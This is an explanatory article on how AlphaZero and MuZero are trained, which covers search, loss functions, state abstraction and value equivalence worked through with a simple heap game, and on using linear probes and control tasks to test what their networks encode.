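# What AlphaZero and MuZero Learn Beyond What Winning Requires

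## How do AlphaZero and MuZero learn, and what are their networks given?

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Both learn by self-play, training on games that the current version of the program plays against itself. AlphaZero, which DeepMind first described in 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). MuZero followed in 2019 and plays the same three games plus 57 Atari 2600 video games. Both play the board games at a superhuman level.

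AlphaZero and MuZero descend from AlphaGo. In *MuZero*, an announcement on DeepMind's website, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) call AlphaGo the first AI program to defeat humans at Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, AlphaGo learned from databases of human games because no scientist had found rules of thumb that worked for Go. AlphaZero and MuZero learn without human games, and nothing in their training tells them to describe a board, count pieces or notice a threat. It is therefore an open question whether their neural networks come to represent the structure of the game and concepts a chess player would recognise, or only what affects the result. The answer also matters for whether an agent's knowledge can be separated from its goal.

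Older chess programs don't raise this puzzle, because people wrote their knowledge in by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that Stockfish, the computer champion of 2016, scored a position by adding up weighted features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero contains none of these hand-written features, so if its network has anything like a notion of king safety, it learned it in training.

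### A chess position as AlphaZero's network receives it

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (*Science*, 2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues report a 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times and lost 6 times. In one game between the two programs, AlphaZero had White, and Stockfish had just moved its queen to f8 on move 29. White could push its pawn from c5 to c6 or its pawn from d4 to d5.

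The network receives this position as a stack of planes, which are 8 × 8 grids with one number per square. Twelve planes hold the pieces, one for each kind of piece on each side, so the plane for White's pawns has a 1 on d4 and on c5, and the plane for Black's queen has a 1 on f8. Two more planes record repetitions, since a threefold repetition is a draw. That makes 14 planes for one position, and the input includes the seven preceding positions in the same format, for 112 planes. Seven more planes record whose turn it is, how many moves the players have made, the four castling rights, and the number of moves without progress (fifty of them also make a draw). The full input is therefore 8 × 8 × 119. The program always turns the board to face the side to move.

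The seven earlier positions in the network's input add only marginally to AlphaZero's playing strength. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, who trained a chess AlphaZero to study what its network had learned, point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) that the current position and its extra planes already capture the full state.

The input passes through 20 layers, each of which outputs a block of 8 × 8 × 256 numbers, or 16,384 activations. Every layer after the first adds a correction to the previous layer's activations and clips the sum to between 0 and 15. The correction comes from convolutions, small filters that combine each square with its immediate neighbours, so information about a queen takes several layers to reach squares on the far side of the board.

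Two small output networks, the heads, read the last layer:

- The policy head returns a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, in an 8 × 8 × 73 block. The square says which piece to pick up. Of the 73 planes, 56 stand for straight and diagonal moves of one to seven squares, 8 for knight moves, and 9 for promotions to something other than a queen. The push to d5 is the entry at d4 in the plane for "one square forward". The program sets illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.
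- The value head returns one number, the expected result of the game, on a scale where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1.

### How the search uses the network

AlphaZero chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a look-ahead procedure guided by its network, rather than simply playing the move to which the network gives the highest probability. In training, each search consists of 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves already in the search tree until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. The network then outputs a value and a set of move probabilities for that position, and the search includes the value in the running average for every move on the path.

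At each step of the walk the search takes the move with the highest score. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the original MuZero paper, write the score as

$$\text{score}(a) = Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N_a}$$

where $Q_a$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, $N_a$ is the number of visits to that move, $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number of visits to all the moves from the same position, $P_a$ is the policy prior (the probability from the policy head), and $c$ is a factor that starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits. MuZero took much of this search over from AlphaZero.

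To apply the formula to our position with invented numbers, suppose that the prior is 0.5 for the push to c6 and 0.2 for the push to d5. After 100 simulations, c6 has 60 visits with an average value of 0.60 (on the search's scale of 0 to 1), and d5 has 15 visits with an average of 0.62. Then c6 scores about 0.70 and d5 about 0.78, so the next simulation goes to d5 despite its lower prior. If d5 keeps returning good values, it will keep getting more visits. Silver and colleagues tracked the search in the real game from a hundred simulations to a million. AlphaZero considered c6 and eventually played d5.

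A simulator, which is ordinary code containing the rules of chess, works out the board after each move, not the network. When the search tries d5, the simulator moves the pawn, the program encodes the new board as 119 planes, and the network evaluates it from scratch. If a line ends in checkmate, the search uses the true result from the simulator instead of the network's estimate.

### The training loop and its loss

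Training begins with random weights. The program plays games against itself, choosing every move by search, and stores each position with two labels. One is $\pi$, the share of visits that each move received. The other is $z$, the result of the game. Each training step then updates the weights on a batch of 4,096 stored positions so as to lower the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

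The term $(z-v)^2$ is the squared difference between the game's result $z$ and the value head's prediction $v$. If the prediction for our position was 0.4 and White went on to win, the term is $(1-0.4)^2 = 0.36$.

The cross-entropy term $-\pi^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}$ measures how far the policy head's probabilities are from the search's visit shares. Suppose 500 of the 800 simulations went to d5, 200 to c6 and 100 to a third move, while the network gave these moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The term is then about 1.33. It reaches its minimum, about 0.90, when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares.

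The term $c\,\|\theta\|^2$ penalises large weights and has nothing to do with chess. Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $c$ is a small constant unrelated to the one in the search formula.

The improved network plays the next games, which yield better labels, and the cycle repeats. In the chess run that Silver and colleagues describe in their 2017 preprint, training took 700,000 steps, 44 million games and about nine hours on several thousand specialised chips. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. McGrath and colleagues trained their version for a million steps and saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every thousand steps. Researchers can use these checkpoints to study when a piece of knowledge appears.

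### Is this training "only on the result"?

Nearly, but the phrase hides two things that matter for what the network might learn.

The policy target comes from the search and gives the share of visits that each move received. All positions in a game share a single result, whereas the visit shares assess the moves in each position separately, so most of the detail in the training signal is about moves. The visit counts derive from the network's own estimates and from finished games that the simulator scores, so they contain no outside expertise and still depend on game results. The network has to predict, in one pass, how a search of 800 simulations would divide its visits, as well as who will win. McGrath and colleagues studied a run in which, in 80% of self-play games, a side resigned once the value estimate gave it an expected score of 5% or less. The result of a game that ended this way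 is partly the program's own forecast.

AlphaZero also has the rules from the start. At every point in the search, a simulator supplies the next position, the list of legal moves and whether the game has ended. The rules also shape the network's input, which includes planes for castling and repetition, and its output, whose planes correspond to the ways pieces move. Silver and colleagues list all of this as domain knowledge. Because the simulator supplies the next position, AlphaZero's training doesn't require the network to predict how a move changes the board.

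### MuZero, which searches without a board

MuZero removes the simulator from the search. In its place it has a learned model with three parts:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation network $h$ turns the observed positions $o$ into a latent state $s^0$, a grid of numbers that represents the position. The dynamics network $g$ takes a latent state and a move $a$ and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward $r$. The prediction network $f$ computes a policy and a value from any latent state, much as AlphaZero's heads do. In chess the latent state is 8 × 8 × 256, the same size as the output of one of AlphaZero's layers, and both $h$ and $g$ have 16 residual blocks.

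The chess position from before enters $h$ as a board with a history of the last 100 positions, which is longer than AlphaZero's. Schrittwieser and colleagues lengthened it so that the model could predict draws correctly, since the fifty-move rule spans a hundred single moves. To try the push to d5, the search gives $g$ the latent state and eight planes that encode the move. One plane has a 1 on d4, another has a 1 on d5, and the rest record that the target square is on the board and that the pawn does not promote. $g$ outputs $s^1$, from which $f$ predicts Black's replies and the value. The search applies $g$ again for every deeper move, so MuZero's network is given an exact board only at the root, while AlphaZero's is given one at every point in the tree.

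The training loss follows from this arrangement. The program picks a position from a stored game and unrolls the model, meaning that it applies $g$ repeatedly, feeding in the moves that the players really made and never looking at the board again. It does so for $K=5$ moves. For our position those would be the push to d5 and the four single moves after it. The loss is

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[E_k^{\text{value}} + E_k^{\text{policy}} + E_k^{\text{reward}}\Big] + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

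Here $k$ counts the moves since the chosen position. The value error compares the prediction $v^k$ with the outcome $z$, and the policy error compares $\mathbf{p}^k$ with the visit shares $\pi$ from the search at that point in the game. The reward error compares $r^k$ with the reward the game gave. In board games the only reward is the result, so Schrittwieser and colleagues drop the reward error. That leaves AlphaZero's two errors, each computed six times, once for the position on the board and once after each of the five moves. Errors after the fifth move are backpropagated through all five applications of $g$ and into $h$, so the first latent state is trained to carry information that helps predict play five moves ahead.

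No term in MuZero's loss compares a latent state with the board, or compares $s^1$, which the dynamics network produced, with the latent state that $h$ would produce from the real board after d5. Earlier learned models mostly tried to reconstruct the true state or the full observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues deliberately avoid this because they think it uses capacity on detail that may be irrelevant to planning. They leave the latent states "free to represent state in whatever way is relevant" to predicting values and policies. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes this as learning a value-equivalent model, which has to get values right but need not describe the environment.

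At the root of its search, MuZero can query the game for the legal moves and discard the others. Deeper in the search it has no such list, and it may follow any move to which the policy gives weight. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that this works because the network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training games. This requires less than knowing the rules, since a network could learn which moves people or programs never play without any separate notion of a legal move.

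AlphaZero's search stops at checkmate and takes the result from the simulator, while MuZero's can continue past it into latent states that correspond to no board position. Training treats the end of a game as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same value however many more moves the search tries.

MuZero searches without using the rules of the game, yet it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. DeepMind's claim that MuZero masters these games without the rules is still a slight exaggeration, because the real game environment enforces them at every move actually played, rejecting illegal moves and determining when the game ends and who wins. The move encoding, with its from-square and to-square, is also a human design. When Schrittwieser and colleagues increased both programs' search time in Go from about 0.1 seconds a move, as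 in training, to as much as 10 seconds, MuZero kept pace throughout with AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator. On Atari, the gains from longer search levelled off at around 100 simulations, which they tentatively attribute to a less accurate model.

### Nothing hidden, and plenty of room

Chess, Go and shogi have no hidden information, and the input planes give both AlphaZero and MuZero the position of every piece. Finding the position of Black's queen in AlphaZero's first layer would therefore be unsurprising. The interesting questions are which information remains in later layers, or after repeated use of MuZero's dynamics network, and what the networks compute that isn't already explicit in the input.

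Lack of space can't settle those questions for chess, because the pieces of the current position fill only 12 planes, or 768 yes-or-no entries, while an AlphaZero layer and a MuZero latent state each have 16,384 numbers. In Atari, MuZero's input is the last 32 screens in colour and the 32 actions that led to them, about 1.18 million numbers, while the latent state is a 6 × 6 × 256 block of 9,216. Successive screens repeat each other a great deal, so the actual compression is milder than that ratio of 128 to 1 suggests, but the network still has to select what to keep before the model makes its first prediction.

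## What is the least a player must know in order to win?

We can work out exactly how much information a player must keep in order to win if the game is small enough to solve by hand, but we can't infer this from the size of MuZero's latent state.

Two players take turns removing one, two or three objects from a heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. A player who faces a multiple of four loses against good play, because the opponent can always take enough objects to make the two moves total four. This leaves a smaller multiple of four each time, until the heap is empty. From any other heap, the player to move wins by taking the remainder after division by four, such as 1 from a heap of 9 or 3 from a heap of 11. A perfect player therefore needs to know only the heap size modulo 4.

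An empty heap also has remainder 0. The player who faces it has lost, and the player who faces a heap of 4 is about to lose, so a player can treat a finished game and a heap of 4 as the same position and still play perfectly. To avoid exceptions for small heaps, we assume that a player who tries to take more than the heap holds loses immediately.

### Which positions may a player merge?

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a state abstraction as a function φ that maps each true state of the environment to an abstract state. A player who uses φ cannot tell apart two states that φ maps to the same abstract state. In the heap game, φ(n) = n mod 4 is a state abstraction.

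*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) classifies abstractions by what they preserve. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard formal model of an agent's problem, consisting of states, actions, rewards, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following π from then on. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity with perfect play from then on. A two-player game fits this model if each position is scored for the side to move and the sign is reversed after each move.

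The table lists the five abstractions from finest to coarsest, with the number of groups each one needs for heaps of 0 to 20. The last column follows the theorems in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a companion paper by the same researchers, Walsh, Li and Littman.

| Abstraction | Two positions may merge if they share | Groups in the heap game | Does planning over merged positions guarantee perfect play? |
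|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi_{model}$ | the reward and the next abstract state for every move | 21 | yes |
| $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ | the value of every move under every policy | 21 | yes |
| $\phi_{Q^*}$ | the value of every move under perfect play | 4 | yes |
| $\phi_{a^*}$ | the best move and its value | 4 | yes |
| $\phi_{\pi^*}$ | the best move | 3 | no |

An abstraction that preserves the one-step model can't merge any two heaps, because heaps of 0, 1 and 2 differ in which moves lose immediately, and larger heaps differ in where taking three leads. An abstraction that preserves values under every policy can't merge them either. For any two heaps, some policy leads from the larger to the smaller in an odd number of moves (from 8 to 4, say, by taking 2, 1 and 1). If both players follow it, the side to move wins from one heap and loses from the other.

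The heaps can be reduced to four groups, based on their remainder when divided by 4, only if perfect play is all that matters. With remainder 1, 2 or 3, the only winning move is to take that number. With remainder 0, every move loses.

In the heap game, preserving all the optimal move values requires no more information than preserving the best move and its value. Walsh and colleagues give an example where it requires more. An agent moves through a small grid and also carries two variables, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, for a penalty that depends on the current colour, and a perfect agent never uses it. To preserve $Q^*$, the agent must still track the colour, because the colour determines how bad this action is. To preserve the best move and its value, it needs only its position on the grid.

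The coarsest abstraction keeps only the best move, and in the heap game it needs three groups. Every move from a multiple of four loses, so "take 1" is as good as any other, and these heaps can join those with remainder 1. A player who looks up the move for each group still plays perfectly, but a player who looks ahead does not. From a heap of 6, taking 2 leaves 4 and wins, while taking 1 leaves 5 and loses, but 4 and 5 are in the same group, so the planner can't tell the two moves apart. AlphaZero and MuZero both look ahead, and for such players Walsh and colleagues identify the smallest abstraction that guarantees optimal planning as the one that keeps both the best move and its value.

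The ordering needs one qualification, because preserving the one-step model doesn't preserve values for policies that respond to irrelevant detail. Suppose some heaps are red and others blue, with no effect on the rules. A red heap of 2 and a blue heap of 2 have the same one-step model, but a policy that takes 1 from the red heap and 2 from the blue one loses from the first and wins from the second. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) find the same limit for measures of similarity between states in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*. They prove that a measure tied to one policy filters out irrelevant noise provided that the policy itself ignores the noise.

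### How wrong may a model be?

MuZero plans with a learned model, which can save effort in a way that merging positions doesn't capture: it can be wrong about what happens next as long as the values come out right. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise with the Bellman operator,

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big]$$

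Here $A$ is the action that π picks in state $s$, $S'$ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The operator takes any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state and returns a new one that looks one step ahead. A learned model has its own operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, computed with its own rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

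$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

A model of the heap game could replace each heap with its remainder. It would then treat a heap of 9 as a heap of 1, so taking 1 object would empty the heap, whereas in the real game 8 objects would remain. A player facing 8 loses under perfect play, just as a player facing 0 has lost, so the model and the game agree on the value of the move if we assess the next heap by its value under perfect play, $v^*$. The same holds for every move from every heap. The model is therefore value equivalent for all policies and the single function $v^*$, even though it gets the number of objects badly wrong.

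If we add a second function to $\mathcal{V}$, such as the number of objects left, the model fails, because it leaves 0 objects where the game leaves 8. Each further function or policy adds a condition, which can only remove models from the set. One such function is 1 for a heap of 8 and 0 for all other heaps. Once the rewards are right, applying the Bellman operator to this function gives the probability of reaching 8. A model that is right for all policies and all functions therefore has every transition probability right. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of such models contains only the true model, or is empty if the agent cannot represent the true model.

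They also bound how fast the set shrinks. A problem with 21 states and three actions, about the size of the heap game up to 20, has 1,260 free numbers in its transition probabilities. If the model has to be right for the three policies that always choose the same action, the bound on how many numbers remain free falls by 63 with each additional independent function and reaches zero at 21 functions.

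Requiring less of a model is useful in practice because agents have limited capacity. In small test problems, including a grid of four rooms, Grimm and colleagues limited the models' capacity and compared training for value equivalence with training to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Planning with the value-equivalent models gave better play throughout, with the largest advantage under the tightest limits.

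### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition leaves open which functions to include. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the choice by applying the Bellman operator many times over instead of once. Repeated application converges to the policy's true value function $v_\pi$ whatever function one starts from, so in the limit only the policies matter:

$$\mathcal{M}^{\infty}(\Pi) = \{\tilde m : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \ \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi\}$$

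A proper value-equivalent model gives each policy in Π the same value it has in the real environment. In the heap game, this requires only that playing each of these policies to the end produces the same winner in the model as in the real game.

The remainder model is properly value equivalent for perfect play, but not if we add a greedy policy, by which both players take three whenever they can. From a heap of 8, the greedy players leave 5, then 2, then nothing, so the first player wins. The remainder model treats a heap of 8 as a finished game that the first player has lost. A model that can also evaluate greedy play has to distinguish 8 from 4, since the greedy first player loses from 4. A model that can evaluate every policy has to distinguish all the heaps, by the earlier argument about odd numbers of moves. He et al. note that proper value-equivalent models correspond to the abstraction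 that preserves $Q^\pi$ for the policies in Π.

A model can value every policy correctly and still misrepresent the environment. In one of the four-rooms experiments, Grimm and colleagues trained models that allowed diagonal steps the real grid forbids, yet gave all policies their correct values because the errors cancelled out. Features that never affect value, such as the background of an image or the colour of a heap, can change in any way in the model.

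Grimm and colleagues prove that a model guarantees optimal planning if it gives every deterministic policy, meaning one that always chooses the same action in the same state, its correct value. They also prove that without further information, no smaller set of policies is enough. The heap game shows why a model must be right about more than perfect play. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that taking 3 from a heap of 5 wins immediately. Perfect players never make this move, so the model still gives perfect play its correct value. But a planner that uses the model will choose the move, leave 2, and lose.

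### What MuZero's loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues (2021) analysed a simplified version of MuZero's training loss that omits the policy term:

$$\ell = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big(V_k - v^k\big)^2 + \big(u_k - r^k\big)^2$$

Here $V_k$ and $u_k$ are the value target and the reward that the game supplied $k$ moves on, and $v^k$ and $r^k$ are the model's predictions. If π is the policy that generated the games, then for some constant $C$

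$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[\ell] \;\ge\; \big\| v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^{K} v_\pi \big\|^2$$

The right-hand side measures how much the true values of π change after applying $K$ steps of the learned model to them. It is zero exactly when the model is properly value equivalent for π, at least in the states that π visits. Driving the loss towards zero therefore drives this error towards zero.

The proof starts from the fact that the average squared error on individual games is at least the squared error of the averages, so the loss bounds errors in expected values. The $k=0$ term compares the network's value estimate with a target that looks further ahead, which bounds how far the estimate is from $v_\pi$. The $k=K$ term bounds the error after unrolling the model, and the triangle inequality combines these two bounds with the reward errors.

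The derivation assumes that the value targets come from the network's current estimates, and that the worst error in the value estimate is at most a fixed multiple of the average error. The constant $C$ also grows without limit as the discount γ approaches 1. The argument as written therefore suits discounted Atari games better than chess scored by its result. In chess the value target is the game's result, so the step that makes $C$ infinite shouldn't be needed.

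A bigger limitation is that the bound covers only the policy that played the training games, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past versions of the policy and training MuZero's model to predict their values too. This raised the median score relative to humans on 57 Atari games by a small but significant margin. The result fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because extra training signals often help for other reasons.

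Later work found a further problem with the value term when the environment is random. The model samples one next state while the target comes from another, so the loss favours a value function that gives the two states similar values. *λ-models* (2023) proves that MuZero's value learning then fails to converge to the expected solution even under very favourable assumptions, and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) gives a similar result for a learned model that is exactly right. Both results require random transitions, so they don't apply to chess, Go or the heap game, where the move determines the next position.

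### The minimum depends on the goal

All of these definitions assume a particular reward, and the least a player must know depends on it. If the heap game is changed so that whoever takes the last object loses, the remainder modulo 4 still suffices. The player to move now loses with remainder 1 and otherwise wins by leaving remainder 1. An empty heap and a heap of 4 still have the same value, but both are now wins for the player to move. A player who knew only the remainder could switch to this opposite goal at once.

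If players may instead take 1 to 4 objects, and the last taker still wins, the remainder modulo 4 is no longer enough. Heaps of 5 and 9 both leave remainder 1, but the player to move loses from 5 and wins from 9 by taking 4. The player needs to know the remainder modulo 5.

The rules could also stay the same while the player gets a new goal, to make the game last at least ten moves. Heaps of 4 and 40 both have remainder 0, but the first can last at most four moves and the second must last at least fourteen. This goal depends on the size of the heap, which a player who kept only the remainder cannot work out.

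Goal-knowledge separability can describe how far an agent's goal could be replaced while its knowledge stays usable. For a player that has kept only the minimum knowledge needed to win, this depends on whether the positions it merged can still be merged under the new goal. A trained network may have kept more than that minimum.

### Required for perfect play, or for a good guess?

"Beyond what winning requires" can mean beyond the minimum for perfect play, or beyond what a limited network needs to estimate a value it cannot compute exactly. These two standards differ greatly in chess.

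To play chess perfectly, a planner needs to know the best move in each position and the position's value (win, draw or loss). Positions that share both can be grouped together. AlphaZero's policy head distinguishes 4,672 conceivable moves, so there are at most 3 × 4,672 = 14,016 groups, and 14 bits are enough to identify one. The grouping ignores material, so a position in which White is a queen up can be in the same group as one in which White is a pawn up, if the same move wins in both. Threats, king safety and pawn structure are unnecessary in the same sense. By this standard, almost any human concept found in AlphaZero's network goes beyond what winning requires, so a search for surplus knowledge is nearly guaranteed to find some.

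Nobody knows how to compute the right group for most chess positions. Even where the rule is known and short, it may be hard to learn. Nim is related to the heap game but has several heaps, and a player may take any number of objects from one heap. If whoever takes the last object wins, the player to move loses exactly when the heap sizes, written in binary one above another, have an even number of ones in every column. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that an AlphaZero-style program had serious difficulty learning Nim, and that the difficulty increased as the board grew. The paper attributes this mainly to the trouble neural networks have with parity (whether a count is odd or even).

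A network's training target also differs from the perfect value, because the network learns to predict the results of games between earlier versions of the same program, which play imperfectly. Two beginners at the heap game might take everything when three or fewer objects remain, and otherwise take one, two or three at random. The first player then always loses from a heap of 4 but wins about 47% of the time from a heap of 8, which is just as lost under perfect play. To predict results between these beginners, a network needs the size of the heap, not just its remainder after division by 4. As the players improve, the results come closer to those of perfect play and the size matters less.

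Material in chess plausibly plays the same role as heap size does between beginners. A player who knew the true value of the position wouldn't need it, but it helps predict who will win when neither side can work that value out. Threats may help in a similar way, since a network that detects a threat to the queen can more easily predict which moves the search will favour.

A limited network doesn't necessarily have to represent material or threats. Search can make up for much of what the network misses, and according to *Impartial Games* it often does so in chess. Representing a threat that search finds within two moves may not be a good use of the network's capacity. Limits can also reduce what an agent needs to know. Grimm and colleagues (2020) show that if an agent can represent only some policies and value functions, a model that is right about those serves it as well as any other. Whether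 AlphaZero's network needs to represent material or threats therefore has to be tested, by checking whether its estimates get worse without them.

Some information is unnecessary both for perfect play and for estimating the result well. For example, once neither side can castle, it doesn't matter for either purpose which of White's two rooks began the game on the a-file. A network that still kept track of this would have learned something it didn't need.

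## How can one tell what a network encodes?

Researchers usually test what a network encodes with a probe, a small model that they train to predict a concept from the network's internal activations. A concept here is a function of the position that people define in advance, such as one that equals 1 if the side to move has a pair of bishops and 0 otherwise. A high probe score alone does not show that the network has learned the concept or that it uses the concept to choose moves.

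### A linear probe and its score

McGrath and colleagues took 100,000 positions from human games, ran each one through a checkpoint of their chess AlphaZero, and recorded the 16,384 activations $\mathbf{z}$ at one layer. They then fitted the prediction

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight per activation and $b$ is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts they also passed the sum through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network's own weights stayed fixed throughout. The fitting minimises

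$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big(g(\mathbf{z}_n)-c_n\big)^2+\lambda\big(\|\mathbf{w}\|_1+|b|\big)$$

where $c_n$ is the value of the concept in position $n$ and $\|\mathbf{w}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The first term is the average squared error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which sets a weight to exactly zero unless the weight reduces the error by more than it costs. Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidents of its training positions.

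McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every concept, layer and checkpoint. They chose λ using 30,000 further positions and scored the probes on another 30,000. They used the same positions for every checkpoint, so any change in score between checkpoints must come from the network.

For concepts with numerical values, the score is

$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-g_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar c)^2}$$

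where $\bar c$ is the average value of the concept. Suppose that a mobility score is −2, 0, 1 and 5 in four positions, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 1 and 4. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 26, so $r^2$ is about 0.92. A probe that always predicted the average would score 0.

For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing is right half the time. They rescaled the accuracy to $2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$, so guessing scores 0, 75% accuracy scores 0.5, and perfect accuracy scores 1.

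### Two bishops

Suppose each side has one bishop. Endings with the bishops on opposite colours are often drawn, so the relation between them matters to a chess player. Let $x$ be 1 if the side to move has its bishop on a light square and 0 if on a dark one, and let $y$ be the same for the opponent. A linear probe can read $x$ and $y$ from the network's input by summing each bishop plane over the light squares. The bishops are on opposite colours when exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is 1, which is an exclusive-or.

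No linear rule gets all four cases right. If a rule answers yes when $w_1x+w_2y+b>0$, the opposite-coloured cases require $w_1+b>0$ and $w_2+b>0$, so $w_1+w_2+2b>0$. The same-coloured cases require $b\le 0$ and $w_1+w_2+b\le 0$, so $w_1+w_2+2b\le 0$, which is a contradiction. A linear rule can get three of the four cases right. For example, "yes if $x+y>0.5$" fails only when both bishops are on light squares. If the four cases are equally common, this rule has a rescaled score of 0.5. A least-squares fit does even worse, because it predicts 0.5 everywhere and has an $r^2$ of 0.

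One hidden unit solves the problem. Let $h=\max(0,\,x+y-1)$, which is 1 if both bishops are on light squares and 0 otherwise. Then $x+y-2h$ equals the concept in all four cases, so a linear probe on $x$, $y$ and $h$ scores 1.

### Why "encodes" has to mean "makes easily available"

The hidden unit added no information about the bishops, since $x$ and $y$ already settle the answer. The data processing inequality makes this general. If each layer computes its activations from the layer before and nothing else, then

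$$I(c;\mathbf{z}^{2}) \le I(c;\mathbf{z}^{1})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another. A concept is a function of the network's input, so the input contains it completely, and later layers can only keep it or lose it. By the same rule, AlphaZero's network can't encode which rook began the game on the a-file once the rooks have long since moved, because its input goes back only seven positions.

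"This layer encodes king safety" therefore can't just mean that the layer contains the information, which is true of the bare board. It has to mean that the layer makes the information easily available. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this idea a definition. Their motivating example is an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, and compare the best prediction made without the activations to the best one made with them:

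$$I_{\mathcal{V}}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(c)\big]\;-\;\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(c\mid\mathbf{z})\big]$$

Here $f(c\mid\mathbf{z})$ is the probability that a predictor gives to the concept's true value $c$ after receiving the activations $\mathbf{z}$, and $f(c)$ is the probability it gives without them. The usable information $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is how much the activations improve its predictions.

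If the family consists of linear rules followed by a sigmoid, and the four bishop cases are equally common, the best rule on $x$ and $y$ always gives a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. Adding $h$ raises it to 1 bit, although the mutual information was 1 bit all along. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear predictors with errors of fixed spread, usable information equals $r^2$ times the variance of the concept. McGrath and colleagues accordingly interpret a rise in $r^2$ from one layer to the next as the network making more information accessible to a linear predictor.

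The definition doesn't specify which probe to use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, reports that some researchers favour simple probes, while others argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information present. For chess, using the most complex probe would defeat the purpose, since a powerful enough probe could work out any concept from the raw board.

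One argument for linear probes is that each of AlphaZero's layers also starts by computing weighted sums of activations. But a probe weighs all 64 squares at once, while one residual block combines a square only with squares up to two steps away. A concept may therefore be linearly decodable from a whole layer even though no single unit in the next layer could compute it.

### Baselines and control tasks

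An untrained network might do as well on the bishops score, in which case the score would not be evidence that training helped. For example, a hidden unit with arbitrary weights, $h'=\max(0,\;0.7x+0.4y-0.5)$, is 0.6 if both bishops are on light squares, 0.2 if only $x$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum $2x+y-5h'$ then gives the right answer in all four cases. An untrained AlphaZero contains many such accidental combinations, because its first layer turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues therefore score every concept on the raw input, the network with its initial random weights, and the trained network.

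A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which it can do only by memorising. They call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's extra 0.1 points on parts of speech are weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe could memorise much more.

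Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. The linear probe's accuracy was 96.3% on an untrained network, 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. By accuracy alone, the second layer was barely better than the untrained network. But its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network and 26.0 for the first layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network and the first layer relied more on recognising individual words.

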